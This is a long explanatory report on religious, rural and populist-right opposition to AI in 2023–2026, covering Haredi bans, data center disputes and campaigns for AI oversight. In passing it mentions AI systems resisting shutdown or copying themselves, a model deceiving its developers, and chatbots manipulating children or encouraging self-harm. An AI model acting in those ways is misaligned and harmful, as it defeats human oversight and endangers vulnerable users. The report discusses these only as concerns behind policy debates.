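Haredi rabbis have gone much further than Orthodox bishops by forbidding their followers to use AI. In April 2023 the religious court of the Skver Hasidim in New Square, New York, banned AI "in every way and form, even via phone". (Hasidim are Haredi Jews who follow hereditary leaders called rebbes.) Shtetl's *Skver bans followers from using artificial intelligence* (2023) reports that the ban's 16 signatories compared AI to an internet connection with no filter, open to abominations and heresy. Ynetnews' *NY rabbis sign statement against AI calling it 'abomination'* adds that rabbis feared people would ask AI instead of them about Jewish law.

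On 4 January 2026, Rabbi Elya Ber Wachtfogel called senior rabbis to an emergency meeting in Lakewood, New Jersey. They had learned that people could call or text AI services from "kosher" phones, which have no web browser or a filtered one. According to Lakewood Alerts' *Gedolei Yisroel Convene in Lakewood for Emergency Gathering to Address AI Dangers*, the rabbis agreed to hold a day of prayer and fasting, on a date not yet set, and to promote phone lines that block AI.

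In February, leaders of the Gur Hasidim called AI the "evil inclination of our generation", according to Israel National News' *Gur Hasidim prohibit use of artificial intelligence* (2026). In late May, Aaron Teitelbaum, who leads one of the two branches of the Satmar Hasidim, said in a live broadcast that young people and married students who used AI were "descending directly into hell". He told followers to report anyone they knew who had a connection to AI.

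### Catastrophe, forbidden material or rabbinic authority?

The Lakewood community site described AI as an "existential spiritual danger". Researchers who warn of human extinction also call the risk existential, but the Lakewood rabbis worried about the survival of a way of life. The dangers reported from their meeting included addiction, false relationships and openings for sin, but not a machine that resists shutdown.

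The details of the Gur ban also suggest that the concern is a persuasive companion that no rabbi supervises, rather than loss of control of AI. Israel National News reports that followers may not converse with AI, even for work, or use an automated customer-service agent. With approval, they may use some tools that produce only an output, such as an image. Someone worried about losing control of AI would have little reason to draw this distinction, since a system can be dangerous whether or not it chats.

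Some Haredi leaders in Lakewood worry that AI will harm marriages and Torah study, as well as give people access to forbidden material. Keene spoke to six Lakewood rabbis and community leaders for *These rabbis are making a case against AI. Will anyone listen?*, three of whom had attended the January meeting. One rabbi feared that people who get used to a chatbot's flattery won't be able to handle friction with a spouse. Another leader objected to AI-written commentary on the Torah because the effort of study, called *ameilut* in Hebrew, is part of what makes it holy. At a second Lakewood meeting that week, Rabbi Malkiel Kotler ruled that studying Torah through AI doesn't merit the usual blessing, according to Yeshiva World News' *Second Lakewood Asifa Addresses Growing Concerns Over AI With Local Roshei Yeshiva*.

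More accurate AI wouldn't satisfy these critics. In *The Haredim's New, Liberal Friend* (Spiriton, 2026), Binyamin Chuta, an Israeli rabbi who rules on religious law, says that even an AI that never made a mistake would be "a rabbi that gives permission for everything", because it would list every opinion and people would choose the easiest. Spiriton's test gives him some support. On a heavily filtered public computer in Bnei Brak, near Tel Aviv, a chatbot discussed theologies with no supreme being and encouraged a supposed student to join the army against his rabbis' instructions.

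An AI company might count some of those answers as successes, because its model was helping an isolated person think independently. A 21-year-old woman who had left a Hasidic community told Spiriton that AI had given her access to work and information. So the rabbis can be right about AI's effect on their authority even if an outsider thinks that effect is good. Better human control over AI wouldn't settle this disagreement, because the rabbis would still object to the values of the humans in control.

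One report suggests a more literal fear. A 32-year-old man from a strict Israeli community told Spiriton that his yeshiva's chief rabbi had said AI would destroy the world. The rabbi said this while conceding that his followers needed the internet to earn a living. The remark is second-hand, and he may have meant only the Haredi world.

### Whether followers obey

*The Jewish Case Against AI* (Byron, 2026) notes that the Lakewood decisions bind only those who accept the rabbis' authority, and that other Haredi groups mocked them. Readers of Yeshiva World News complained that the rabbis were judging something they had never used. One suggested that the rabbis prove they were serious by refusing donations from businesses that use AI.

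AI use is probably common among ultra-Orthodox Jews in the United States. NEWSru.co.il's *В хасидских общинах США ведется дискуссия о допустимости использования ИИ* (2026), a Russian-language summary of Times of Israel reporting, describes an informal 2025 survey there by Ruth Tsuria of Seton Hall University. She found that 94% of her ultra-Orthodox respondents used AI at least weekly and two-thirds had asked it about Jewish law. People who answer an informal survey may well be online more than their neighbours, so 94% is likely too high for the whole community, but even a much lower figure would mean that many people ignore the bans.

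Haredi rabbis had to respond to the internet before they had to respond to AI. In 2012 some 40,000 Haredi men filled a New York baseball stadium to hear speeches against the internet. Ayala Fader, an anthropologist who studies technology in these communities, told Keene that leaders originally wanted a total ban but soon settled for filters. Chabad, a Hasidic movement known for its outreach, has gone beyond filtering. NEWSru.co.il reports that in 2025 its representatives asked the computer scientist Moshe Koppel to build a chatbot that answers from rabbinic literature. Koppel says it is for learning and shouldn't replace a living rabbi.

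### Muslim authorities and the Dajjal

Muslims could compare AI to the Dajjal, a deceiver who, in Islamic tradition, appears before the end of the world and claims to be God, until Jesus returns and kills him. In hadiths, reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did, the Dajjal is blind in one eye, commands the sky to rain and seems to bring a dead man back to life. The comparison is easy to make because a camera has a single lens, like the Dajjal's one working eye, and a computer can imitate a dead person's voice.

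Muslims were connecting the Dajjal with technology long before chatbots. In *The Road to Mecca* (1954), Muhammad Asad, an Austrian-born convert, interpreted the Dajjal as modern technical civilisation, which sees material progress with one eye and is blind to spiritual life. Popular videos now present AI as the Dajjal or his instrument. Asad was criticising a whole civilisation and its values, while the videos single out one technology. A large audience for such a video doesn't show that viewers agree with it, let alone that a recognised scholar does.

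Prominent Muslim institutions have addressed more ordinary questions. In January 2023 the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, led by the jurist Abdallah bin Bayyah, joined Catholic and Jewish representatives in endorsing the Rome Call, a Vatican-backed statement of principles such as transparency and accountability. In August 2025 Egypt's Dar al-Ifta, a state body that issues religious rulings, hosted a conference on preparing muftis, the scholars who give such rulings, for the age of AI. The theme resembles the Haredi worry about who answers a believer's questions, though the Egyptian response was training rather than a ban.

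Evidence on ordinary Muslims is thin. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2012, at least half of Muslims in nine of 23 countries expected the Mahdi, a guided leader associated with the last days, to come in their lifetime. This result and the high scores of American Muslims on the End of World Beliefs Scale give some reason to expect that some Muslims would listen to apocalyptic claims about AI. But neither survey measured how many Muslims connect AI with the Dajjal.

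### Calming, channelling and amplifying alarm

Most Orthodox bishops have tried to calm people, but often without addressing their specific fears. Someone who fears that an implant is the mark of the beast may be advised to spend less time online. The Russian church was more direct in 2001, when some believers were refusing taxpayer numbers and a theological commission concluded that accepting one was neither a matter of faith nor a sin. An equally specific statement on AI might counter apocalyptic websites better than another general endorsement of science, although nobody has tested this.

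Haredi leaders heighten alarm about AI and respond to it with household rules. None of the measures reported from Lakewood required anything of a government or an AI company. Campaigners can't count the planned fast as support for regulation, and a follower could obey every instruction without forming an opinion on whether companies should build superintelligence. Political support could grow quickly if a rebbe endorsed a bill, because some Hasidic communities in New York tend to vote as their leaders advise.

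The Muslim institutions in Abu Dhabi and Cairo have responded to concern about AI with ethical principles and training for scholars. This keeps the discussion away from the Dajjal, but it may also leave that topic to the video makers, just as Orthodox bishops have left discussion of the Beast to anonymous writers.

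## Rural communities and the fights over data centers

Clergy have mostly discussed AI as something their followers might consult or obey, but many rural Americans encounter it through proposals to build data centers nearby. These are warehouses of computer servers where AI companies train and run their models. They can cover hundreds of acres and need huge amounts of electricity, and developers increasingly want to build them in the countryside. Residents have often resisted, and national campaigners who want controls on AI have taken up their cause. But residents who oppose a data center may never have heard the argument that people could lose control of AI, and may not believe it if they have.

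### Rural attitudes to AI

Rural Nebraskans already distrusted AI in 2024, before data centers became a national controversy. *Rural Poll shows many unfamiliar with and distrustful of AI* (Vogt, 2024) reported that just over half were not at all confident that AI was being used in the public's best interest, and another 31% were only slightly confident. Most expected AI to harm society (62%) and job opportunities (64%), but 44% expected it to help health care and 40% agriculture. The pollsters mailed questionnaires to more than 5,800 households, and 1,010 replied. People who felt well informed about AI trusted it more. Vogt concluded that education matters, but people who already like AI may read more about it.

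The Nebraska poll had no urban respondents for comparison. In a 2025 poll by EPIC, the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, 15% of rural adults thought AI would do more to help society than to hurt it, compared with 25% of urban adults. The gap was about as wide for the economy (16% versus 26%) and for people's own lives (15% versus 27%). Rural Americans are evidently less hopeful about AI, but people who don't expect it to help may expect it to change very little.

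*Rural Americans are Concerned About the Impact of Data Centers* (White, Low and colleagues, 2026), published in the University of Illinois's farmdoc daily, reports results from their Gardner survey. The survey reached about 1,000 adults online in February 2026, with quotas for region, income, age and gender. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how worried they were that AI would lead to higher electricity costs, overuse of water and loss of farmland. They worried most about electricity costs, which averaged 5.17 overall and 5.41 among rural residents. More than half of rural residents rated this worry 6 or 7, a share 11 percentage points higher than among urban residents. Rural residents were also more worried than urban residents about loss of farmland, which averaged 4.56 overall. Overuse of water averaged 4.77, with no significant difference between rural and urban residents.

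These differences are modest. All three outcomes concerned data centers, so the survey can't show whether rural people are more afraid of what AI systems might do.

The dispute reached the countryside because developers began planning more data centers there. According to Pew Research Center figures cited by White and colleagues, only 13% of existing data centers are in rural areas, but 67% of planned ones are. About 39% of planned centers would go to counties that have none. Farmers have begun to receive offers far larger than they could have expected a few years ago. Darbro, in a University of Chicago publication on sustainability, describes two farmers in northern Kentucky, Ida Huddleston and Delsia Bare, who turned down $26 million for their land.

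Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reported that 71% of adults opposed one near them in March 2026, with no meaningful difference between urban and rural areas. Rural communities stand out mainly because developers are proposing to build there.

### A power plant in Tucker County

The dispute in Tucker County, West Virginia, began in March 2025, when a local environmentalist spotted a legal notice in a newspaper. Fundamental Data, a company from Purcellville, Virginia, wanted to build a power plant near the small towns of Thomas and Davis. WV Legals' *Air Quality Permit Notice Ridgeline Facility* gives the site's coordinates, how many tons of each pollutant the plant could release per year, and a planned start in 2027 or 2028.

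Alan Tomson, the mayor of Davis, heard about the plant from a conservation group. He told Tony Pipa, the host of the Brookings podcast episode *Will a data center be good for Thomas and Davis* (2025), that he then called the mayor of Thomas, the county commission president and the head of the economic development authority. None of them had heard of it either. Dan Parks, who runs a local news site, broke the story, and more than 400 people attended a town hall meeting in April, about a hundred of them by video. The next day some of them founded the group Tucker United.

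Residents had little information about the project. State regulators had received Fundamental Data's *Division of Air Quality Permit Application Submittal* (2025) on 18 March, but the public version was heavily redacted, and the company said the missing details were confidential. Parks said nobody knew whether the electricity was for AI or Bitcoin mining, or who was behind the company, which was registered in Delaware. Fundamental Data later told The Wall Street Journal that the project could cover 10,000 acres and become one of the largest data center campuses in the world. The size of the power plant is also unclear from the coverage. Brookings gave it as 1,500 megawatts, while NPR's *Plans for a data center threaten scenic wilderness and dark skies* (2026) put the first part at roughly 785 megawatts.

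The residents Pipa interviewed talked about water, diesel fumes, the nearby school, the night sky and a tourist economy that had taken decades to build. Others told NPR that the project reminded them of the logging and coal companies that had stripped the valley and left its river acidic. But the county commissioners wanted the tax revenue, and Parks said some long-established families suspected that newcomers who like to ski and cycle don't care whether anyone else can earn a living.

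Nobody in Pipa's programme said that AI itself was dangerous. Walt Ranalli, a former mayor of Thomas, asked why the developer couldn't pipe the gas eight miles away and build there. Moving the site would address much of his objection, but it wouldn't address a fear of the AI systems the data center would run.

By late 2026 the residents hadn't stopped the project, but they hadn't lost either. The state approved the air permit in 2025, and its Air Quality Board rejected all but one of the objections in February 2026, Schulz reported in *Regulators Reaffirm Approval For Microgrid Generator, Data Center In Tucker County*. Two of the three appeals court judges asked to step aside from the case after environmental groups raised conflicts of interest, Legal Newsline reported. In August the court dismissed the appeals because it lacked jurisdiction, without deciding whether the permit was proper.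 The groups could still take the case to the state's Supreme Court, Coyne (2026) noted in *WV Intermediate Court dismisses environmental groups’ challenges to Fundamental Data permit*. The company hadn't yet applied for the state certification that large data centers need, saying its project was still "conceptual".

### Secrecy, state laws and false claims

Developers compete for land and power, so they usually want secrecy while they choose a site and often ask local officials to sign confidentiality agreements. Residents may then learn of a project only after officials have promised land or tax breaks, and learn at the same time that people they elected had kept it from them. In Waterloo, Iowa, residents discovered that the city had promised a developer lower taxes and a site for $1. *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (Miklian, 2026) describes how they pressed for a pause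 on new projects, which the council adopted.

Rural residents may find out about data center projects especially late because many have few local newspapers. Miklian found that in 60% of counties with at least three news outlets, local or regional journalists had reported on a project by the time it first appeared in public records. In counties with fewer outlets, the figure was 40%.

Brookings' *The local implications of data centers for rural communities in the US* (2026) summarises a symposium at which participants said that distrust, misinformation and opaque negotiations often contributed to opposition. They thought that in many places people cared more about losing their way of life and control over its future than about electricity or water. If they are right, a developer that pays for its own power lines addresses only some of the residents' concerns.

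Officials in Tucker County hadn't been told about Fundamental Data's project, so they weren't keeping it secret. On the day the company applied for its permit, legislators proposed HB 2014, which soon became law and barred local governments from using zoning or other rules against such projects. The original version sent all the property tax to the state, and the final one returned 30% to local governments. Residents of Thomas and Davis had good reason to feel that the law was about them, although it applied statewide.

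Mural (2026), in *Harvard scholar*, reports that New Hampshire's legislature defeated a similar bill in May 2026. In Hood County, Texas, officials rejected a six-month pause after a state senator urged the attorney general to intervene. Developers have also sued a township in Michigan and a county in North Carolina over their zoning decisions. Residents can conclude from each of these episodes that local objections count only until someone more powerful overrules them.

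False claims spread easily when so much is kept secret. In November 2026 a Substack post claimed that West Virginia's legislature had passed HB 2014 on the day the company applied for its permit, and blamed an "elite" that doesn't care about Americans. The bill was only introduced that day, and became law six weeks later, on 30 April. Randy Smith, the president of the state Senate, made the opposite mistake when he suggested that the company had applied "long before" the bill appeared. Each error suited the person who made it. The real timing was already suspicious, although it doesn't prove that anyone coordinated the two events.

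Honest people also have to guess when details are redacted. Tomson estimated from the redacted application that the site might hold fifty or a hundred data centers. Developers also give false impressions, particularly about jobs. Harvard Gazette's *Why are communities pushing back against data centers* (2026) calls the promise of a local technology economy false and reports that a finished data center often employs just 20 to 50 people.

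A resident who has been through this might readily believe that AI companies hide the dangers of their products. That could make the loss-of-control argument easier to accept. But the same resident may trust a federal AI regulator no more than the state agency that approved the power plant.

### The November 2026 ballot measures

By October 2026, Miklian had counted 603 local restrictions on data centers in 445 counties, 534 of them adopted that year. The count is provisional because the compilers of the underlying records had marked many for further checking. More than half of the counties (256) had no recorded project when they acted. People there may have objected to the AI industry in general, but councils also had a practical reason to act early, because a pause on new applications may not stop a project that already has its permits.

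CNBC, quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), counted 41 local measures affecting data centers on 3 November ballots in 10 states. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*, reported that voters approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centers, including five complete bans, and defeated 13 that favoured them. In the remaining measure, voters in Harwood, North Dakota, rejected a review requirement for certain developments, including data centers. Miklian counted 42 questions in eight states, apparently without Harwood's, and found that the industry lost all of them. The median vote for the restrictive side was 77.2%.

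These votes were landslides, but in places where opponents had already organised. Byrne (2026), in *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers*, found in September that 31 of the 38 measures then planned for the year came from citizens' petitions. More than half of November's measures were in Ohio, according to Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. The places that voted also included suburbs and small cities, so the results don't measure rural opinion.

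The wording of the measures is some evidence of what their supporters wanted. According to Bonatesta, Grove City, Ohio, now requires voter approval for any development that covers more than 50 acres, draws more than 20 megawatts or uses more than half a million gallons of water a day. The rule could also apply to a factory. Four other Ohio towns banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, which keeps the largest buildings out of town but leaves companies free to train the same AI models elsewhere.

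### Did opponents mention AI itself?

Journalists who covered the elections mostly listed local worries. Trapnell mentioned water, electricity, land and noise. In *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, Betz (2026) added local control and the rapid expansion of AI infrastructure. No exit poll of these voters included a question about loss of control over AI, so the best evidence on that concern comes from national surveys and from what opponents say elsewhere.

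In April 2026, Gallup asked opponents of data centers to explain their view in their own words. Half mentioned resource use, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. About one in five mentioned local quality of life, and a similar share mentioned costs such as higher utility bills. Concerns about AI, both general and specific, were secondary. They made up most of the remaining answers and could have included anything from lost jobs to fake videos.

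In June, the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) surveyed more than 3,200 adults. The most common words in opponents' explanations were "water", "resources" and "environment". But when given a list of five factors that included AI development, nearly 80% of opponents said all five had influenced them. Similarly, in surveys about AI risk, many people agree with a concern they wouldn't have raised themselves.

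The Virginia researchers also asked people who didn't support a local data center what one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000. People who thought the data center would help cause human extinction would presumably want more, unless they expected the company to build it elsewhere anyway. But 22% would accept only a rebate above $1 million, and some of them may object to AI on principle.

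*The Infrastructure Divide*, a study by Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026), looked at arguments people made without being polled. It covers 798 Reddit posts and more than 102,000 comments. A language model sorted the posts by stance, and a further analysis grouped the arguments against data centers. Of these arguments, 42.8% were about resource use and 34.2% were about disputed siting decisions and secrecy. The two smaller groups were about politics and corporate accountability. Worries about AI were evidently not common enough to form their own group, though they could have ended up in any of these four. Reddit users also don't represent rural America.

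Comments at local meetings would be better evidence. Rauh, Reece and Simko (2026), in *Local community opposition to data centers is clear and growing*, analysed the text of 1,707 meetings and found that members of the public, rather than officials, were driving the opposition. The categories quoted in OK Energy Today's *Findings of a data center study* (2026) included utilities, land use and economic development, but not AI itself. Searching the transcripts may well show whether speakers raised it.

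Perhaps the strongest evidence against a close link between fear of AI and opposition to data centers comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026). Only 29% of heavy AI users expected AI to harm the country, compared with 54% of people who hadn't used it in the past month. Yet 60% of heavy users opposed a local data center, close to the 64% of non-users who did. The gap should have been much larger if fear of AI were the main reason for the opposition. Opposition also rose during 2026 while expectations about AI stayed the same, which again suggests that the two are largely separate.

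By contrast, a survey by Zencity, a company that measures public sentiment, found that people familiar with AI were more likely to support data centers, according to Route Fifty's *Water, electricity remain major data center concerns, survey says* (2026). The results were also unusual because more respondents supported building new data centers (35%) than opposed it (30%). Even so, 86% said the effect on local water was important to their decision.

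### Distrust with a different history

In Memphis, xAI built a supercomputer near Boxtown, a mostly Black neighborhood. AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers*, a critical account from an advocacy group, says the site operates 35 gas turbines without pollution controls or adequate permits. Boxtown residents had fought off a planned crude-oil pipeline a few years earlier. They could see the turbines as another case of a company sending its pollution to a Black neighborhood, even if they had no opinion about AI.

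Stokes County, North Carolina, has elements of both histories. Its commissioners rezoned about 1,845 acres for a data center in January 2026. Darbro links the opposition to a 2014 spill of 39,000 tons of coal ash into the Dan River from a site run by Duke Energy, which is expected to power the data center. A legal group suing the county has also pointed to the environmental burdens on Black communities along the river.

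White residents of Tucker County have an old grievance too. Ranalli said outsiders were treating West Virginia "like a colonial state", and an absentee company owns the proposed site. Boxtown's residents might recognise the complaint about extraction, but they would have reason to add race to it. If a campaigner tells both communities that powerful companies are endangering them, both may agree but have different dangers in mind from the one the campaigner means.

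### A first step or a land dispute?

Rural resistance to data centers may be a first step toward concern about AI. People who start out worried about their water supply may go on to ask what the data center is for and whether anyone should build AI systems at all. Or the resistance may be a dispute over land and utilities, much like earlier fights over wind farms and gas wells, in which the computers inside the building hardly matter to the people opposing it.

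Some evidence supports the idea that opposition to data centers is a first step toward concern about AI risk. In Gallup's March survey, 71% opposed a local AI data center, while 53% opposed a local nuclear power plant. A commentator in The Spectator (2026), who had documented hundreds of rejected renewable energy projects, thought the anger at data centers was different, partly because people distrust the technology industry and its very rich owners. Mural connects the resistance to a wider unease about AI-generated "slop", a possible financial bubble and dependence on phones. However, none of these concerns is about extinction. Jobs might also explain much of the gap in Gallup's survey, because a nuclear plant offers many more permanent ones than a data center.

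The evidence so far better fits a dispute over land and utilities, which distrust of companies and state governments has made more bitter. Both readings could still be true of different people, or of the same person at different times. Tucker United has already moved from opposing one project to raising money for a food pantry and discussing the county's economy. Its roughly 400 contacts could take up AI regulation, but they could just as easily lose interest in AI once the developer leaves.

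Researchers could test whether data center disputes lead residents to worry about AI more broadly by interviewing the same people before a project is proposed, during the dispute and a few years after it ends. If they do, opponents should become more worried about losing control of AI than similar people in counties without a project, and they should stay worried after the developer has gone. They should also support limits on AI companies whose data centers are hundreds of miles away.

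An experiment could show more quickly whether AI itself drives the opposition. Researchers could describe a building with the same water use, noise and number of jobs to everyone, but tell a random third that it would train advanced AI, another third that it would store hospital and bank records, and the rest that it was a factory. Equal opposition in all three groups would mean that AI had little to do with it. If the AI version drew much more opposition, the researchers would still have to ask why, because a truck driver who fears for his job and a neighbour who fears superintelligence would both oppose it.

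## The populist right's campaign for AI controls in the United States

Some of the national campaigners who joined the data center fights belong to President Trump's own movement. In the summer of 2026, the group Humans First co-hosted a protest in New Jersey against a data center that CoreWeave planned to build. According to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, the group's chair, Amy Kremer, had helped organise the rally that preceded the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Her group has also asked the federal government to test the most powerful AI models and decide whether companies may release them.

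Trump's movement, often called MAGA after the slogan "Make America Great Again", is divided over AI controls. Woolf, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, describes a split between technology investors such as Marc Andreessen and Peter Thiel, who want few rules, and nationalist populists such as Steve Bannon, a former White House strategist who hosts the podcast War Room. The populists distrust both large companies and the government, and in 2025 they helped defeat the technology industry in Congress.

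### The 2025 fight over state AI laws

That spring, Republicans added a provision to Trump's budget bill that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. They later changed it so that states that went on regulating AI would lose federal subsidies for broadband or AI infrastructure (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). Supporters said that American companies couldn't follow fifty sets of rules and still keep ahead of China. The House passed the bill before the provision had attracted much attention. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman, said afterwards that she would have voted no if she had known the provision was there.

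The opponents included left-wing senators, union leaders, religious conservatives and Bannon. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Woolf that her state had just passed a law to protect children from AI and that Congress was about to undo it. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the Republican governor of Arkansas, and 16 other governors wrote to Congress that they supported Trump's vision of American dominance in AI, but not a measure that took away their power to protect citizens. People who wanted light regulation could join people who wanted heavy regulation because both wanted the states to decide.

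Ted Cruz, who led the Senate Commerce Committee, tried to save the measure by negotiating with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee. Their compromise cut the ban to five years. It also exempted some state laws, including those on child sexual abuse material and on using a person's likeness without consent, according to the Washington Examiner's *Republican deal to limit AI regulations in GOP megabill falls apart*. But the exemption did not cover laws that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. In a collection of objections published by the Senate Commerce Committee, Bannon and the conservative activist Mike Davis called this a "semi-truck sized" loophole. The collection also quoted the liberal consumer group Public Citizen making much the same point.

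According to Broadband Breakfast's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban*, Davis urged viewers of Bannon's show to call their senators and reject an "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists". He told The Verge that 3,000 people had contacted senators 9,000 times. He also texted Trump, advising him to stay neutral, and he and Bannon offered Blackburn their support if she left the deal. She left it on the evening of 30 June and, with Democrat Maria Cantwell, proposed removing the whole provision. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it shortly after four the next morning.

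That margin makes the opposition look stronger than it was. Cruz voted to remove the ban once he had lost, and the only senator who voted to keep it, Thom Tillis, opposed the wider budget bill. Cruz said his compromise would have passed easily if Blackburn had stayed. Jim Steyer, who runs a children's advocacy group and opposed the ban, also thought it had looked as if it could survive a few hours earlier. The outcome therefore depended on a few Republicans. Bannon's audience was well placed to put pressure on them, but so were the governors and the parents who said chatbots had harmed their children, and nobody can separate the three groups' effects.

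The public argument was about children, musicians and states' rights, and had little to do with losing control of AI. But the vote also left states free to pass laws on catastrophic risks. Supporters of preemption tried again that November, and Trump then turned to an executive order against state AI laws. Even the prospect of the order provoked hard-right podcasters who rarely criticise him, according to an article republished by the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank.

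### The superintelligence statement

The populists' next joint text was directly about loss of control. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done "safely and controllably" and strong public support for it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named Bannon among the signatories. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), also names the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, and the papal adviser Paolo Benanti.

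The sentence doesn't specify a law, agency or penalty, which makes it easy to sign. One signatory could have in mind a treaty with China, and another a ban that applies only in the United States.

The institute released a national poll with the statement. It found that 64% of Americans thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it was safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the existing unregulated development. The 64% figure is the relevant one. The poll doesn't support Max Tegmark's claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", because people can dislike having no regulation and still want their country to build superintelligence first.

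No ban has followed. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce one with Greg Casar, the Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*).

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The Future of Life Institute then tried to turn this list of names into a programme. It invited about 90 people to a private meeting at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans, and none of them knew who else was coming, according to Nguyen in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*. The institute's *Keep The Future Human* page dates the meeting to 26–28 January 2026. Participants included church leaders, trade unionists, MAGA commentators and people who had urged Sanders to run for president. The organisers invited nobody from the AI industry because they had seen companies dominate earlier meetings.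 At least 94% of those present supported each position in the final text.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March, contains 33 principles under five headings. Bannon, Beck and the two evangelical leaders endorsed it, as did the teachers' union leader Randi Weingarten and Susan Rice, a national security adviser to Barack Obama. The declaration's site now lists more than 900 individuals and 313 organisations, including Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division.

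Only a few of the principles depend on the loss-of-control argument. These would prohibit superintelligence on the same two conditions as the October statement, require an off-switch, and forbid designs that let a system copy itself, improve itself without people or resist shutdown. They would also require independent review before anyone develops a highly autonomous system that people might not be able to control. Most of the rest would make sense even if AI always did what its owners wanted. These include criminal penalties for some executives and opposition to monopolies, legal personhood for AI and chatbots that exploit children's emotions. The principle on safety testing before release is about whether chatbots make users suicidal or worsen mental illness, and doesn't mention bioweapons or escape from control.

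Some supporters also endorsed less than the full text. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a trade union body, published its own statement, which supported "the spirit" of the principles, affirmed the five headings and added eight demands about workers. This makes it unclear how much the institute cares about superintelligence.

In the polling on the declaration's site, 80% of 1,004 likely voters chose keeping humans in charge "with strong oversight and limits" and 10% chose fast, lightly regulated AI. These results also call for caution, because a voter who wanted people in charge but few regulations had no suitable answer.

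The declaration is a statement of principles that the government hasn't adopted. The institute supported it with advertising in five states and planned to spend up to $8 million on the ads, according to *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026). Woolf reports that technology companies and investors had pledged $200 million to two political groups that planned to oppose AI sceptics in the 2026 elections.

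### Humans First and its letter to Trump

Joe Allen, a former concert rigger who covered technology for War Room, had been using the phrase "humans first" since at least May 2025. That summer, he says, he began discussing a new organisation with leaders of the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the 2023 statement on extinction. Two people from the center registered the organisation, Humans First, in California in January 2026. The center also gave it a loan, which Humans First hadn't repaid by that summer. Kremer wouldn't tell Transformer the amount.

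At first Humans First had a conservative wing under Kremer and a liberal wing under Alexander McCoy, a former Marine who had helped organise events for Kamala Harris. In March the group held a town hall in a Manhattan church, where 50 to 75 people talked about jobs, surveillance and electricity bills. Organisers also suggested that AI could surpass human intelligence and kill everyone, according to Spitfire News. A month later the group announced that it was now an organisation of conservatives working for an "America First AI policy", with Kremer in charge. The liberal wing was to become a separate organisation. Allen, who had wanted to keep the two wings together, left the group.

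On 18 May the conservative group published its letter to Trump, signed by more than 60 of his allies. The Washington Stand's *The MAGA Revolt Against AI Reveals a Deeper Battle Over Authority* (2026) counted more than 30 pastors among them. Other signatories included Bannon, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, according to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*. The signatories asked Trump for an executive order requiring companies to submit potentially dangerous frontier models for testing and government approval before deploying them. They pointed out that the government already controls nuclear materials and certifies aircraft.

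The signatories mainly warned of catastrophic misuse, in which an advanced model might help someone design a bioweapon, break into critical infrastructure or manipulate financial markets. Testing before release could also catch a model that deceives its developers. The signatories' published case doesn't depend on that, so a pastor could sign without believing that an AI system would ever pursue its own aims.

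Trump didn't grant the request in the form they wanted. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), his executive order in June set up a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice. The letter didn't necessarily cause any of this, since Axios had reported that the White House was already considering stronger rules when the letter arrived.

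In October, Humans First published a wider platform that called for export controls and visa restrictions (Gold 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*).

### Children, jobs, oligarchs and blasphemy

If engineers found a way to make every AI system obey its owner perfectly, researchers who fear a superintelligence with its own aims would lose their main worry. Most of the populist campaigners would still have nearly all their reasons for wanting AI controls, because few of those reasons depend on humans losing control of AI.

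Kremer told the Washington Examiner (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026) that she joined because of stories about chatbots manipulating children or helping adults to kill themselves. Paxton, a former teacher and school counsellor, said society shouldn't "beta-test on our kids". An obedient chatbot could still harm a child if its owner profited from keeping the child talking. Bannon has warned his audience for more than a year that AI could destroy jobs. Companies would find it easier to replace their staff with software that never disobeyed.

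AI that perfectly obeyed its owners would strengthen the populists' complaint about technology "oligarchs". Kremer says the billionaires who removed Trump from social media and silenced people who questioned the official account of COVID-19 now want to build dangerous AI without limits. If they completely controlled a superintelligence, they could silence far more people. This serious argument about concentrated power gives researchers and populists a shared reason to restrain AI companies, but a technical solution to the control problem would satisfy only the researchers.

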